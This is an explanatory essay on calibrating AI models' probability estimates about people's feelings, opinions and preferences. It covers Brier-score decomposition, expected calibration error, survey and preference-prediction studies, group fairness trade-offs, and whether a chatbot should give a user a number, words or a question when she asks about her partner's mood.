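Corrections often transfer badly even between sets of factual questions. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections learned on one set of mathematics questions, or on one model, worked unevenly on others. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a correction learned on one set of mathematics problems did worse on another set than the uncorrected token probabilities. Questions about a stranger's preferences differ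 from mathematics problems much more than these sets differ from each other.

The booking app's developer therefore needs answers from the app's own users to the question the app will ask. A few hundred answers can be enough for a rough correction. If 140 of 200 claims stated with 90% confidence turn out to be true, the corrected figure is 70%, with a margin of error of about six points either way. The developer should recheck the correction after changing the model or the prompt, since either change can affect how often claims stated with 90% confidence are true.

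## Test the stated probabilities against people's answers

The booking app's developer might find that the model's probabilities have the same Brier score as stating the base rate for every user. The probabilities may be unrelated to individual users' answers, or they may distinguish between users well but be too extreme. Recalibration helps only in the second case, so the developer needs to find out which problem the model has.

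### Three parts of a Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to answer this question by splitting the Brier score. Put all the claims with the same stated probability into one group. If group $k$ contains $n_k$ claims with a stated probability of $p_k$, and a share $\bar{o}_k$ of them prove true, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - \bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

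where $N$ is the total number of claims and $\bar{o}$ is the base rate. Calibration error grows as the stated probabilities move away from the true frequencies. Resolution lowers the score, and it grows as the groups' true frequencies move away from the base rate. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the people. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the claims are true, and nothing the system does can change it.

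Suppose an app predicts whether each of its users is satisfied, and 60% of them are. It assigns a 90% probability of being satisfied to half of its users, and 75% of that half are satisfied. It assigns 30% to the rest, and 45% of them are satisfied.

| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
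| 90% and 30% | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 75% and 45% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.24 | 0.2175 |

The app says 90% when the true frequency is 75%, and 30% when it is 45%. Both figures are off by 0.15, so the calibration error is 0.15 squared, or 0.0225. The true frequencies are also 0.15 away from the 60% base rate, so the resolution is 0.0225 too, and the error from overconfidence exactly cancels it. Changing the app's figures to 75% and 45% removes the calibration error and leaves the resolution unchanged.

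The app stated a gap of 60 percentage points between its two groups when the real gap was 30. If a system gets the average right but exaggerates every difference by a factor of $c$, its calibration error is $(c-1)^2$ times its resolution. Doubling the differences therefore cancels the benefit of knowing about them, and tripling them adds an error four times as large as that benefit.

Even the corrected app predicts its users' answers only weakly. Its resolution is 0.0225, about 9% of the 0.24 that a perfect predictor would have. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between the corrected probabilities and the users' answers.

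Small samples make resolution look better than it is. If a system sorted 200 users at random into ten groups of 20, the groups' satisfaction rates would still differ by chance, and the measured resolution would average about 0.011, nearly half of the app's. To correct for this, the developer can run the shuffling test and subtract the average resolution after shuffling from the measured resolution.

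### Expected calibration error

Papers about language models more often report expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort claims into bins by stated probability, commonly ten bins of equal width, and average the gaps between the stated probabilities and the frequencies:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left|\bar{o}_k - \bar{p}_k\right|$$

Here $\bar{p}_k$ is the average stated probability in bin $k$. The satisfaction app has an ECE of 0.15 (15 percentage points) before the correction and zero afterwards. An app that stated 60% for everyone would also have an ECE of zero.

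*ConfidenceBench* (2026), the test with 200 unpublished questions, explains that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating its true belief. Someone who thinks a claim is 75% likely expects a score of about 0.19 if she says 75%, and a worse score of 0.21 if she says 60% or 90%.

ECE can also miss errors inside a bin. If claims given 61% are true 69% of the time and an equal number given 69% are true 61% of the time, the bin looks perfect even though the claims given the higher probability were true less often. In small samples, ECE overstates error. A perfectly calibrated system with probabilities near 60%, tested on 20 people per bin, would have an ECE of about nine points by chance. Developers should report ECE together with the Brier score, the Brier score from always stating the base rate, and the number of people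 in each bin.

### Probabilities for survey answers

The most direct evidence about opinions comes from Chen and colleagues. They also had four models give a probability for every possible answer to questions from two surveys, one on American social attitudes and the other on values in 63 countries. They then compared the results with their demographic lookup table.

The comparison used two scores, log-loss and the Brier score, and lower is better for both. Log-loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual answer, so a probability of 50% scores 0.69 and a probability of 1% scores 4.6. The Brier score in this study adds up the squared errors for all the answer options, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and shouldn't be compared with the satisfaction app's 0.24. The lookup table's scores are in brackets.

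| Model | American survey, log-loss | American survey, Brier | World survey, log-loss | World survey, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 (0.81) | 0.52 (0.50) | 1.76 (1.70) | 0.80 (0.71) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 (0.81) | 0.52 (0.50) | 1.88 (1.85) | 0.81 (0.74) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.03 (0.80) | 0.62 (0.50) | 2.26 (1.85) | 0.89 (0.73) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.86 (0.81) | 0.53 (0.50) | 1.94 (1.85) | 0.82 (0.74) |

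No model beat the lookup table on either score in either survey. On the American questions, three of the four models came close. A log-loss of 0.84 means the model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 43%, compared with 44% for the table. The lookup table's scores vary between rows because some models often failed to return usable probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 85% of the world survey, so its results there mean little.

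The models did well at estimating how a whole population would answer. On the American survey, their probabilities, averaged over everyone, almost matched the real spread of answers. They erred in predicting who would give which answer, because they exaggerated the influence of demographics, as they had for attitudes to gender roles.

The exaggeration was even greater for Americans' confidence in banks. Political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in people's answers but up to 67% of the variation in the models' predictions. The share of people with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. In the world survey, people with different levels of education differed by less than five percentage points on whether government should provide for everyone, but a model's predictions differed by 74 points.

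Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically made the gap between groups 2.3 times its actual size in the American survey and 2.5 times in the world survey. Both figures exceed two, the point at which exaggeration cancels the benefit of knowing how groups really differ. However, the model gave one answer per person in this version of the test, and that format itself exaggerates gaps. If a model estimates that 60% of a group would agree, it may answer "agree" for every member. Asking for probabilities should avoid that problem, but the models still overstated the influence of demographics when they gave them.

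In September and October 2026, several companies released "decision models", which return only a probability for each point on a rating scale, with no text. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 14 of them on 100 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work, engagement and attitudes to change. Each model received 11 facts about each employee, such as age, education and position.

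The researchers used the ranked probability score, which suits ordered answers because it penalises near misses less than distant ones. On a five-point scale, it is the average of four Brier scores, for the claims that the person's answer is 1, at most 2, at most 3 and at most 4.

| Forecast | Error compared with other people's answer frequencies |
|---|---|
| Regression on the same 11 facts | 1% lower |
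| Best decision model | 6% higher |
| Median decision model | 20% higher |
| Equal probability for every answer | 42% higher |
| Worst decision model | 55% higher |

The frequencies came from 163 other respondents. Most of the models' extra error came from getting the average answer wrong. For example, employees gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average of 1.86 out of 5, but Microsoft-Decision-1 predicted 3.86. It seems to have treated most negatively worded statements as if they were positive.

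The models picked up something about individuals, since they ranked people's answers about as well as the regression did, but they spread their predictions too far apart. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė mixed each model's probabilities with other people's answer frequencies, the best mixtures gave the model a weight of only 5% to 25%. The results ranged from 0.5% worse than the frequencies alone to 0.9% better.

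Ordinary language models made worse forecasts before correction. The researchers gave 30 of the profiles to each of 31 models 20 times and used the spread of each model's answers as its forecast. Errors were 41% to 104% higher than when the forecast was how often other people gave each answer, largely because the models' repeated answers varied too little. This result, measured against people's own answers, supports the warning about treating agreement between samples as confidence.

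The study covers one online sample in one country. A regression fitted to 163 people may also miss patterns that a larger sample would reveal, so the 11 facts could probably improve predictions by more than the 1% found here. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a confident, accurate forecast of someone's attitude to her job from her age, education and position.

### Probabilities for what people prefer

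An earlier result was more encouraging. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave models a description of a person and asked them which of two responses that person would choose and how certain they were, from 1 to 100. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right on PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and OpinionQA, a collection of survey answers.

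| Data | Certainty of 80 or more | Lower certainty |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 108 of 120 (90%) | 612 of 871 (70%) |
| OpinionQA | 385 of 480 (80%) | 1,526 of 2,535 (60%) |

A gap of 20 percentage points is large enough to be useful. GPT-4's certainty also fell when it had less information. When the researchers told it only where a person lived, its stated certainty never reached 80 on either collection.

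But GPT-4 gave a certainty of 80 or more for only 12% of the PRISM judgements and 16% of the OpinionQA ones, so an app that withheld judgements below that level would withhold most of them. Because high certainty was so rare, whether a judgement reached 80 explains only about 2% of the variation in whether it was right. The result also didn't hold for GPT-3.5, which was right on OpinionQA 57% of the time when its certainty was high and 58% when it was low.

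Later work has focused on making the predictions more accurate. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements of chatbot replies from 32 trained annotators, then had models predict each annotator's new judgements from examples of their earlier ones. This raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over predictions made without any information about the annotator. Records of the annotators explaining their choices aloud helped most, while records of how they moved through the task often made predictions worse. The main results measure accuracy, not confidence, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 certainty test directly with newer models.

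Another approach builds uncertainty about the user into the model. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, developed a reward model, which is a program that scores chatbot replies by how much a person would like them. It scores every reply according to several shared styles of preference, and estimates from a user's past choices which styles fit her. If those styles disagree about which reply is better, the model moves its probability towards 50%:

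$$P(\text{she prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}$$

Here $d$ is A's average lead over B across the styles, weighted by how well each style fits her, and $v$ is the variance of that lead between styles. An average lead of 2 gives a probability of 88% if the lead is the same for every style, but only 73% if the variance is 8.

On PRISM, this model had an ECE of 0.027, compared with 0.084 for a reward model that made the same predictions for everyone. The Brier score fell only from 0.240 to 0.224, when always predicting 50% would score 0.25, and accuracy rose from 60.1% to 61.8%. The new model's probabilities were therefore fairly well calibrated, but most of them must have been close to 50%.

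Recalibrating the shared model might also achieve some of the gain without any personal data. Its ECE of 0.084 implies that calibration error adds at least 0.007 to its Brier score, since the average of the squared gaps can't be smaller than the square of the average gap. Recalibration should therefore lower the score to about 0.233 or less, leaving the personal model ahead by at most 0.01. Lee and colleagues' calibration results don't include a recalibrated shared model. In a separate test on summaries, the personal model lowered ECE from 0.135 to 0.076 with 100 training examples per user, but raised it slightly, from 0.116 to 0.122, with 150.

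*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* has the strongest result for an individual's reactions. Its models received 3 to 72 of a user's past likes and dislikes on a Luxembourgish news site and predicted the next one. The test covered 783 users, none of whom were in the training data.

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.064 | 0.248 |
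| Ministral 3 8B, without training on the task | 53.6% | 0.200 | 0.294 |
| Ministral 3 8B, trained on other users' reactions | 75.8% | 0.006 | 0.162 |

About 61% of the reactions in the data were likes, so stating 61% every time would score roughly 0.238. That beats both the untrained model and predictions based on the user's own record. Three past reactions are a poor basis for a probability, because someone who has liked three comments out of three gets a prediction of 100%. The trained model's error was about a third lower than the error from always stating 61%, and its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated.

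This shows that a fairly small language model can produce informative and calibrated probabilities if it learns from thousands of people doing the same thing. It doesn't show how much the model knew about each user. The researchers used different users for training and testing but apparently not different comments, so the model may have learned from other users that a particular comment was popular. Neither of the study's comparison methods used other people's reactions to the same comment. Likes are also public, and a reader may like a friend's comment to show support even if she finds it silly.

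### Emotions, traits and intentions

Evidence about emotions is harder to interpret because researchers often use other people's ratings as the right answers. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) tested eight models on 14 qualities of texts, including politeness, humour and emotion. A model rated each text from 0 to 100 and stated the probability that its rating was close enough to the human one, for example within ten points.

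The average ECE of the stated confidence ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across models. GPT-5-mini ranked texts most like people did, but its stated confidence was still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.47. For emotion, GPT-5-nano's ECE was 0.24 on how positive a text was, 0.49 on how much arousal it expressed and 0.45 on how much control it expressed.

Wang and colleagues then recalibrated the figures using 1,000 rated texts from each collection. Platt scaling cut GPT-5-nano's average ECE from 0.40 to 0.02, but it also pushed nearly all the probabilities towards the base rate. They call this "resolution collapse" and prefer temperature scaling, which keeps the figures further apart. I think their results favour Platt scaling, which lowered the Brier score from 0.376 to 0.161. Temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.258, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Platt scaling normally keeps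 the figures in the same order, so it can't remove information they contained about which ratings were right. If the corrected figures are nearly identical, the original ones probably contained little of that information.

The same study shows that keeping only confident answers can make an estimate worse. In a test on minutes from the US central bank, GPT-5-nano underestimated the relationship between the bank's stance and inflation, at 0.048 compared with 0.086 from human labels. Keeping only the sentences with confidence above 90 lowered the estimate further, to 0.026. A developer who wants to copy GPT-4's success with high-certainty judgements therefore has to check that the chosen model's more confident answers are also more accurate.

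There is much more evidence about some inner states than others. For opinions and attitudes, several studies have scored probabilities against people's own answers, and models that received only a demographic profile did no better than simple statistics. For preferences, there are good tests on chatbot replies and online comments, and training on similar people's choices clearly helps. But these are narrow kinds of preference, so the tests are little help in judging whether Maya wants a quiet restaurant.

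Few tests seem to have scored stated probabilities against people's own reports of emotion. The research on speech and social media posts compared predicted emotions with self-reports, but that doesn't show whether predictions given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. For personality, a developer can calculate a probability from a correlation, as in Anna's case, but the calculation assumes a bell curve and still needs checking against questionnaires. There seems to be even less direct evidence for intentions, since predicting a click differs from predicting what someone plans to do. In all three cases, developers should treat a model's probabilities as untested until they have checked them against answers from the system's own users.

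### When overall calibration hides a minority

A system can pass all these tests on average and still be wrong about a small group. If an app says there is a 70% chance that each of 1,000 customers is satisfied, and 700 of them are, the figure is right on average. It could still be wrong for the 100 customers who write to the company in their second language.

| Customers | Number | Stated probability | Satisfied | True frequency |
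|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-language writers | 900 | 70% | 657 | 73% |
| Second-language writers | 100 | 70% | 43 | 43% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 70% | 700 | 70% |

The app's ECE is zero, yet the app overestimates satisfaction among second-language writers by 27 percentage points. Perhaps they write politely even when they are dissatisfied, and politeness raises the model's estimates. Using each group's true frequency would improve the Brier score only from 0.210 to about 0.202, so a developer who looked at the overall score might not think the problem worth fixing.

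Calibration within groups is the stricter requirement that each stated probability match the frequency in every group that matters. To check it, the developer compares the stated probabilities with the true frequencies separately for each group. This takes more data than an overall check. With 100 second-language writers, the margin of error on 43% is about ten points, and with 25 it is about 19. Smaller groups, such as older women who write in their second language, may need a survey of their own.

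A gap between groups can also come from how people report their feelings. If people in one culture avoid the ends of a rating scale, fewer of them will choose "very satisfied" even if they are just as satisfied. The app's probability may then be wrong for their answers but accurate for how they feel. The developer could compare the groups on a second question with a different format before deciding what the gap means.

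A system could pass this check by stating 73% for every first-language writer and 43% for every second-language writer, so the developer also needs to measure resolution within each group.

### Equal calibration can mean unequal mistakes

In general, no system can be calibrated within each group and also make mistakes equally often in each, though it might seem fair to require both. The exceptions are when the groups have the same base rate or the predictions are always right. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a version of this result in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova reached a similar one independently.

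For example, a company wants to phone its unhappy customers. Its system gives each customer either an 80% or a 20% chance of being unhappy, and the company phones everyone given 80%. The figures are correct in both groups of 100 customers below.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers given 80% | 50, of whom 40 are unhappy | 20, of whom 16 are unhappy |
| Customers given 20% | 50, of whom 10 are unhappy | 80, of whom 16 are unhappy |
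| Unhappy customers in total | 50 | 32 |
| Unhappy customers the company doesn't phone | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Happy customers the company phones | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

An 80% means the same thing in both groups, but an unhappy customer in group B is much more likely to go without a call. Fewer people in group B are unhappy, so the system gives fewer of them a high figure and gives 20% to a larger share of the group's unhappy customers.

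The company could reduce the difference by raising the stated probabilities for group B, but then fewer than 80% of the group B customers given 80% would be unhappy. If it shows the figure to anyone, it should keep it calibrated within each group, because readers will take 80% to mean 80% whichever group the customer belongs to. It can leave the probabilities unchanged and change whom it phones. For instance, calling a random sample of customers given 20% would reach some of group B's unhappy customers.

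## Choose between a number, words, a question and silence

A developer may do better not to show a number for how someone feels, even if it is well calibrated. The choice is hardest when the user asks about somebody else. Suppose Leila has told her boyfriend Tom that she must work on Saturday, the day of their planned trip. His messages are usually long and full of jokes, but this time he writes "ok", then "whatever works", then nothing for three hours. She pastes the conversation into a chatbot and asks how likely it is that he is angry. The chatbot could answer "73%", give a rough range with its reasons, describe several readings of the messages and suggest that she ask him, or decline to guess.

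### What a number can do that "probably" can't

If the chatbot tells 1,000 users that their partners are "probably" angry, and 550 of the partners later say they were, nobody can tell whether it did well. If it said 73% each time, it was 18 points too high, and the developer can correct it. Vague claims about feelings are especially hard to prove wrong. "Tom may be a bit upset" is compatible with Tom being furious, and the word "may" also allows for him being cheerful.

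*Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) cites research showing that people prefer to give probabilities in words, whose vagueness protects their credibility after a wrong forecast, but prefer to receive them as numbers.

Readers also disagree about what the words mean. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common. If Leila thinks Tom loses his temper easily, she may take "Tom is likely angry" to mean that he almost certainly is.

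Words can be scored too, once someone has established what they mean. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) treat each phrase as a spread of probabilities. "Maybe", for instance, could be a curve that peaks at 50%, with four-fifths of its area between 20% and 80%. They fitted such curves to a survey of 142 radiologists, then compared the wording of 2,662 chest X-ray reports with the more detailed CT scans of the same patients. Radiologists were generally overconfident when they wrote "likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly". The method can recommend changes in wording, such as replacing some uses of "likely" with "may".

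Wang and colleagues also asked language models to state their confidence in factual answers, either as a probability or by choosing a phrase. The table shows the expected calibration error before any correction.

| Model | Science questions: probability | Science questions: phrase | Common misconceptions: probability | Common misconceptions: phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
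| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The phrases did better every time, but the researchers had converted them to probabilities using meanings that GPT-4o supplied. In a separate comparison, they took the phrases and meanings from a survey of 123 people, and the error on science questions was 0.19 to 0.22, compared with 0.09 to 0.13 for GPT-4o's phrases. Leila has never seen GPT-4o's definitions, so the calibration she experiences will probably be worse than the table shows.

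Newer models don't use hedges very consistently either. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They measured how consistent a model's repeated answers were when it used each hedge. The meaning of a phrase was fairly stable within one set of questions but shifted between sets. Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across sets, but for several, much of that similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when they left out unhedged sentences. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from whether it says "perhaps" or "probably".

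A developer who prefers words should use a fixed table to convert the corrected probability into a phrase, instead of letting the model choose one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses such a table in its reports, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Studies that Bodenberger and Thommes cite found that printing the range beside the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

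### What readers do with stated confidence

Users may not interpret a percentage the way a statistician does. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight chatbot users an answer marked with 85% confidence. Some took this as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer. Several participants changed their interpretation during the interview.

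Most of the eight people preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. But in the experiment that followed, with 5,151 American adults, percentages produced the lowest initial trust of any format. Each person saw one answer, either right or wrong, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The differences between formats were small and disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

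People also responded only weakly to the level of confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the stated confidence affected ratings about as little as whether the answer was correct. A developer therefore can't assume that a user who sees "30%" will treat the claim as probably false.

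Warren and colleagues found that high confidence in a wrong answer damaged trust most when people discovered the error. In ordinary use, Leila may never discover such an error. She might treat Tom coolly all evening because she believes he is angry, and take his puzzled reaction as confirmation.

Other experiments suggest that stated confidence changes people's reliance on AI more than it improves their judgement. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low AI confidence reduced trust and slowed diagnosis. High confidence raised trust slightly but made performance slightly worse, probably because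 people relied on the AI too much.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that helps to explain such results. Confidence scores made users more willing to accept recommendations with high scores, but their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. But Leila knows how Tom behaves when he is angry, so if the chatbot signals that it is unsure, she may be able to fill in what it lacks. That benefit is plausible but unproven, because these experiments didn't involve the feelings of someone the user knows.

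Describing a chance in words can also change how people value it. Bodenberger and Thommes gave 200 people in Britain lottery tickets that could win £2, and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Some read that a win was "likely", and others that its probability was 75%. At medium and high chances of winning, people valued the tickets less when they read words. This held even for those who translated the phrase into the intended number, so the vagueness itself seems to have put them off. This is a reason to prefer numbers, but the study only covered winning money. Earlier research suggests that people's dislike of vague odds may not extend to losses, so the result may not apply to Leila, who is worried about something unpleasant.

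### How many digits the evidence supports

The commonest complaint about "73%" is false precision, which means stating a number more finely than the evidence behind it can support. Suppose the developer has checked 50 claims like the one about Tom, and about 70% proved true. The margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the true rate could easily be 60% or 80%. For a margin $m$ around a rate $p$, the number of checked claims needed is

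$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Estimating a rate near 70% with a margin of error of 3 points takes about 900 claims. The table applies the formula to the margin that each style of rounding implies.

| Figure shown | Implied margin | Checked claims needed near 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, rounded to the nearest ten | 5 points | 320 |
| 75%, rounded to the nearest five | 2.5 points | 1,300 |
| 73% | 0.5 points | 32,000 |
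| 73.4% | 0.05 points | 3.2 million |

The checked claims must all have similar stated probabilities, so a system that uses the whole scale needs several times as many checked claims. The formula accounts only for sampling error, not for differences between the volunteers and Leila and Tom, or for changes in the model's figure when the developer rewords the prompt. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that displayed confidence can falsely reassure people when the developer tested it on material different from what the system handles in use, and recommends using confidence figures to decide what to check.

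Rounding confidence to the nearest 10% discards very little information. If 73% is exactly right and the system shows 70%, the expected Brier score rises by 0.03 squared, or 0.0009. For any calibrated forecast, the increase is at most 0.0025. The developer can store the unrounded figure for scoring and show users the rounded one.

A range such as "57% to 83% likely to be angry" sounds like a statement about how angry Tom is. It would be clearer to write, "In tests on messages like these, about six to eight in ten senders later said they were angry."

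### Objections on Tom's behalf

Suppose Leila asks Tom if he's angry, and he says he's just tired. If her phone still shows a 73% chance that he's angry, she may decide he is lying, because a figure that looks like a measurement can seem more reliable than his own account of his feelings.

Supporters of numbers have a good answer to this. The 73% was a forecast of what Tom would report, so his answer settles the claim. The developer tested the system against what people said they felt, which provides no evidence that it can detect anger they deny, so its estimate is no reason to reject his answer. The chatbot should explain this if Leila comes back with his reply, but many users won't come back and will draw their own conclusions.

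Better predictions strengthen another objection, the loss of privacy. If Tom is depressed and has told nobody, an accurate estimate based on his messages exposes him more than a bad one would. People reveal a good deal without meaning to. In a 2013 study of Facebook Likes by Kosinski and colleagues, a program given one gay man and one heterosexual man could tell which was which 88% of the time. The best reply is that friends make such guesses too, and Leila could have noticed the same signs herself. That has some force for anger in messages Tom sent to her, since he knew she would try to interpret them. It has much less for his sexuality or mental health, which he may have deliberately kept out of the conversation. Changing "73%" to "probably" would hardly protect him, so if the inference itself is the problem, the chatbot should decline to make it in any format.

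Tom is also absent, so he can't point out that he was on a train, or that Leila left out the message in which he mentioned a deadline. But people who ask a friend for advice also tell only their side, and a rule against discussing absent people would prevent almost all advice about relationships. The chatbot can limit the problem by tying its claims to the messages and asking Leila what else was going on. It still needs to be more cautious than a friend, because a model that mistakes short replies for anger will misjudge people who always text briefly, across thousands of conversations. Its answer may also change how Leila treats Tom, and therefore how he feels.

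### Leila's own guess is no safe alternative

If the chatbot gives no estimate, Leila will make her own, and people are overconfident about each other. *The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990) reports five studies in which people predicted which of two responses a particular person would give, and said how sure they were. They were overconfident about both roommates and people they had only interviewed. Their overconfidence was greatest when they were very sure, and when they predicted something that most people wouldn't do. *From The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* puts the overconfidence at roughly 10 to 15 percent, over more than 10,000 judgements in this research and a companion project.

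Trying harder to imagine Tom's point of view probably won't help. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 24 experiments on tasks such as recognising emotions and predicting a partner's preferences. They found no consistent evidence that imagining another person's perspective makes you more accurate, although about two-thirds of people in a separate survey expected it to.

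In a final experiment with 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors could use any strategy, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, and some spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

| What the predictor did | Answers predicted exactly | Answers they thought they had predicted exactly |
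|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 of 20 | 12.6 of 20 |
| Imagined the partner's perspective | 4.0 of 20 | 13.5 of 20 |
| Asked the partner about every statement | 8.6 of 20 | 14.8 of 20 |

Asking about the statements improved people's accuracy more than their confidence. It added 3.7 correct answers but only 2.2 to the number people thought they had right. Imagining made people slightly more confident but added no correct answers. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a wider review, also concludes that asking is the most widely effective method, but that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective one.

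A chatbot that reasons at length about Tom's messages may resemble the partners who imagined a day in the other's life, because it thinks more without gaining any information. Only Tom can supply that information, and he might not be candid. People have little reason to hide their views on consumer products, but someone angry about a cancelled trip may well say that everything is fine.

### When assistants should act, hedge or ask

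Assistants face a similar choice when they remember something about the user's tastes. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, a Meta study by Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), classifies a preference as established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has replaced it. For example, a user's preference for savoury food is established when she states it, uncertain when she later mentions exploring local bakeries, and revised when she says she has come to enjoy something sweet.

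The researchers showed people 500 conversations in five languages and asked which reply they preferred. They then built a benchmark of about 25,000 conversational turns and tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model wrote its own reply to each turn. In a separate test, each model picked one of four candidate replies, two of which were acceptable.

| Evidence about the preference | What people wanted | Acceptable replies when models wrote their own | Acceptable replies when models picked from four |
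|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Act on it (90%) | 83% | 90% |
| Uncertain | Ask, check or hedge (82%) | 37% | 82% |
| Revised | Ask, check, hedge or update (94%) | 48% | 84% |

The models could usually recognise a suitable reply but often failed to write one. When the evidence was uncertain, 59% of their replies mainly acted on the old preference, and even the best model, GPT-5.4, replied acceptably only 62% of the time. General instructions about when to ask or hedge didn't fix this, because they tended to make the models cautious even about established preferences. But when the researchers specified the right strategy for a particular turn, the models followed it 95% of the time. A developer might therefore get better results by having the system choose between acting, hedging and asking in a separate step before writing a reply, but this would need testing.

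Language models wrote the benchmark's conversations and judged most of the replies, with people checking samples. The study also measured which replies people liked, not whether acting on the old preference would have turned out well. Its users could answer a question about themselves, but Leila's chatbot can't ask Tom directly. It can ask Leila what happened and has to rely on her to ask him.

The companies' own rules allow all these options. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI tells the models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. They should use ordinary conversational language and avoid percentages unless the user asks for them. Leila's "how likely" arguably counts as asking. OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong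 answer, and a confident wrong answer. This ranking is hard to apply to a probability, because a single case can't show whether "55%" was right.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, to admit uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. A model could follow this in numbers or words, but the confidence it honestly reports may still be badly calibrated.

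### Four replies to Leila

Whether Leila needs a number depends on what she plans to do. Suppose leaving Tom angry overnight would be five times as bad as the awkwardness of sending him a friendly message. If the message would clear things up, she should send it whenever the chance that he is angry exceeds 20%. Almost any plausible estimate is higher than that, so it makes no difference to her whether the figure is 45% or 73%. If she is thinking of getting out of work on Saturday, which would be three times as bad as the awkwardness, the threshold rises to 60%. An unchecked figure could do the most harm here, because an error of 15 points could change her decision.

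**"73%"** answers the question directly, and a rounded version could be useful if the developer has defined "angry" and tested thousands of similar cases. Without such tests, it is only a number the model produced. Leila also can't tell whether the figure already accounts for Tom usually being talkative.

**A rough range with reasons.** The chatbot might reply, "Perhaps 40% to 70%. His messages are much shorter than usual, which can be a sign of annoyance, but people also write like this when they're busy." The reasons are an improvement because Leila can check them. She may know, for example, that Tom has a deadline on Fridays. But a chatbot that has never been tested on such messages has no more basis for "40% to 70%" than for "73%", and the range may make it look as if someone has calculated the uncertainty.

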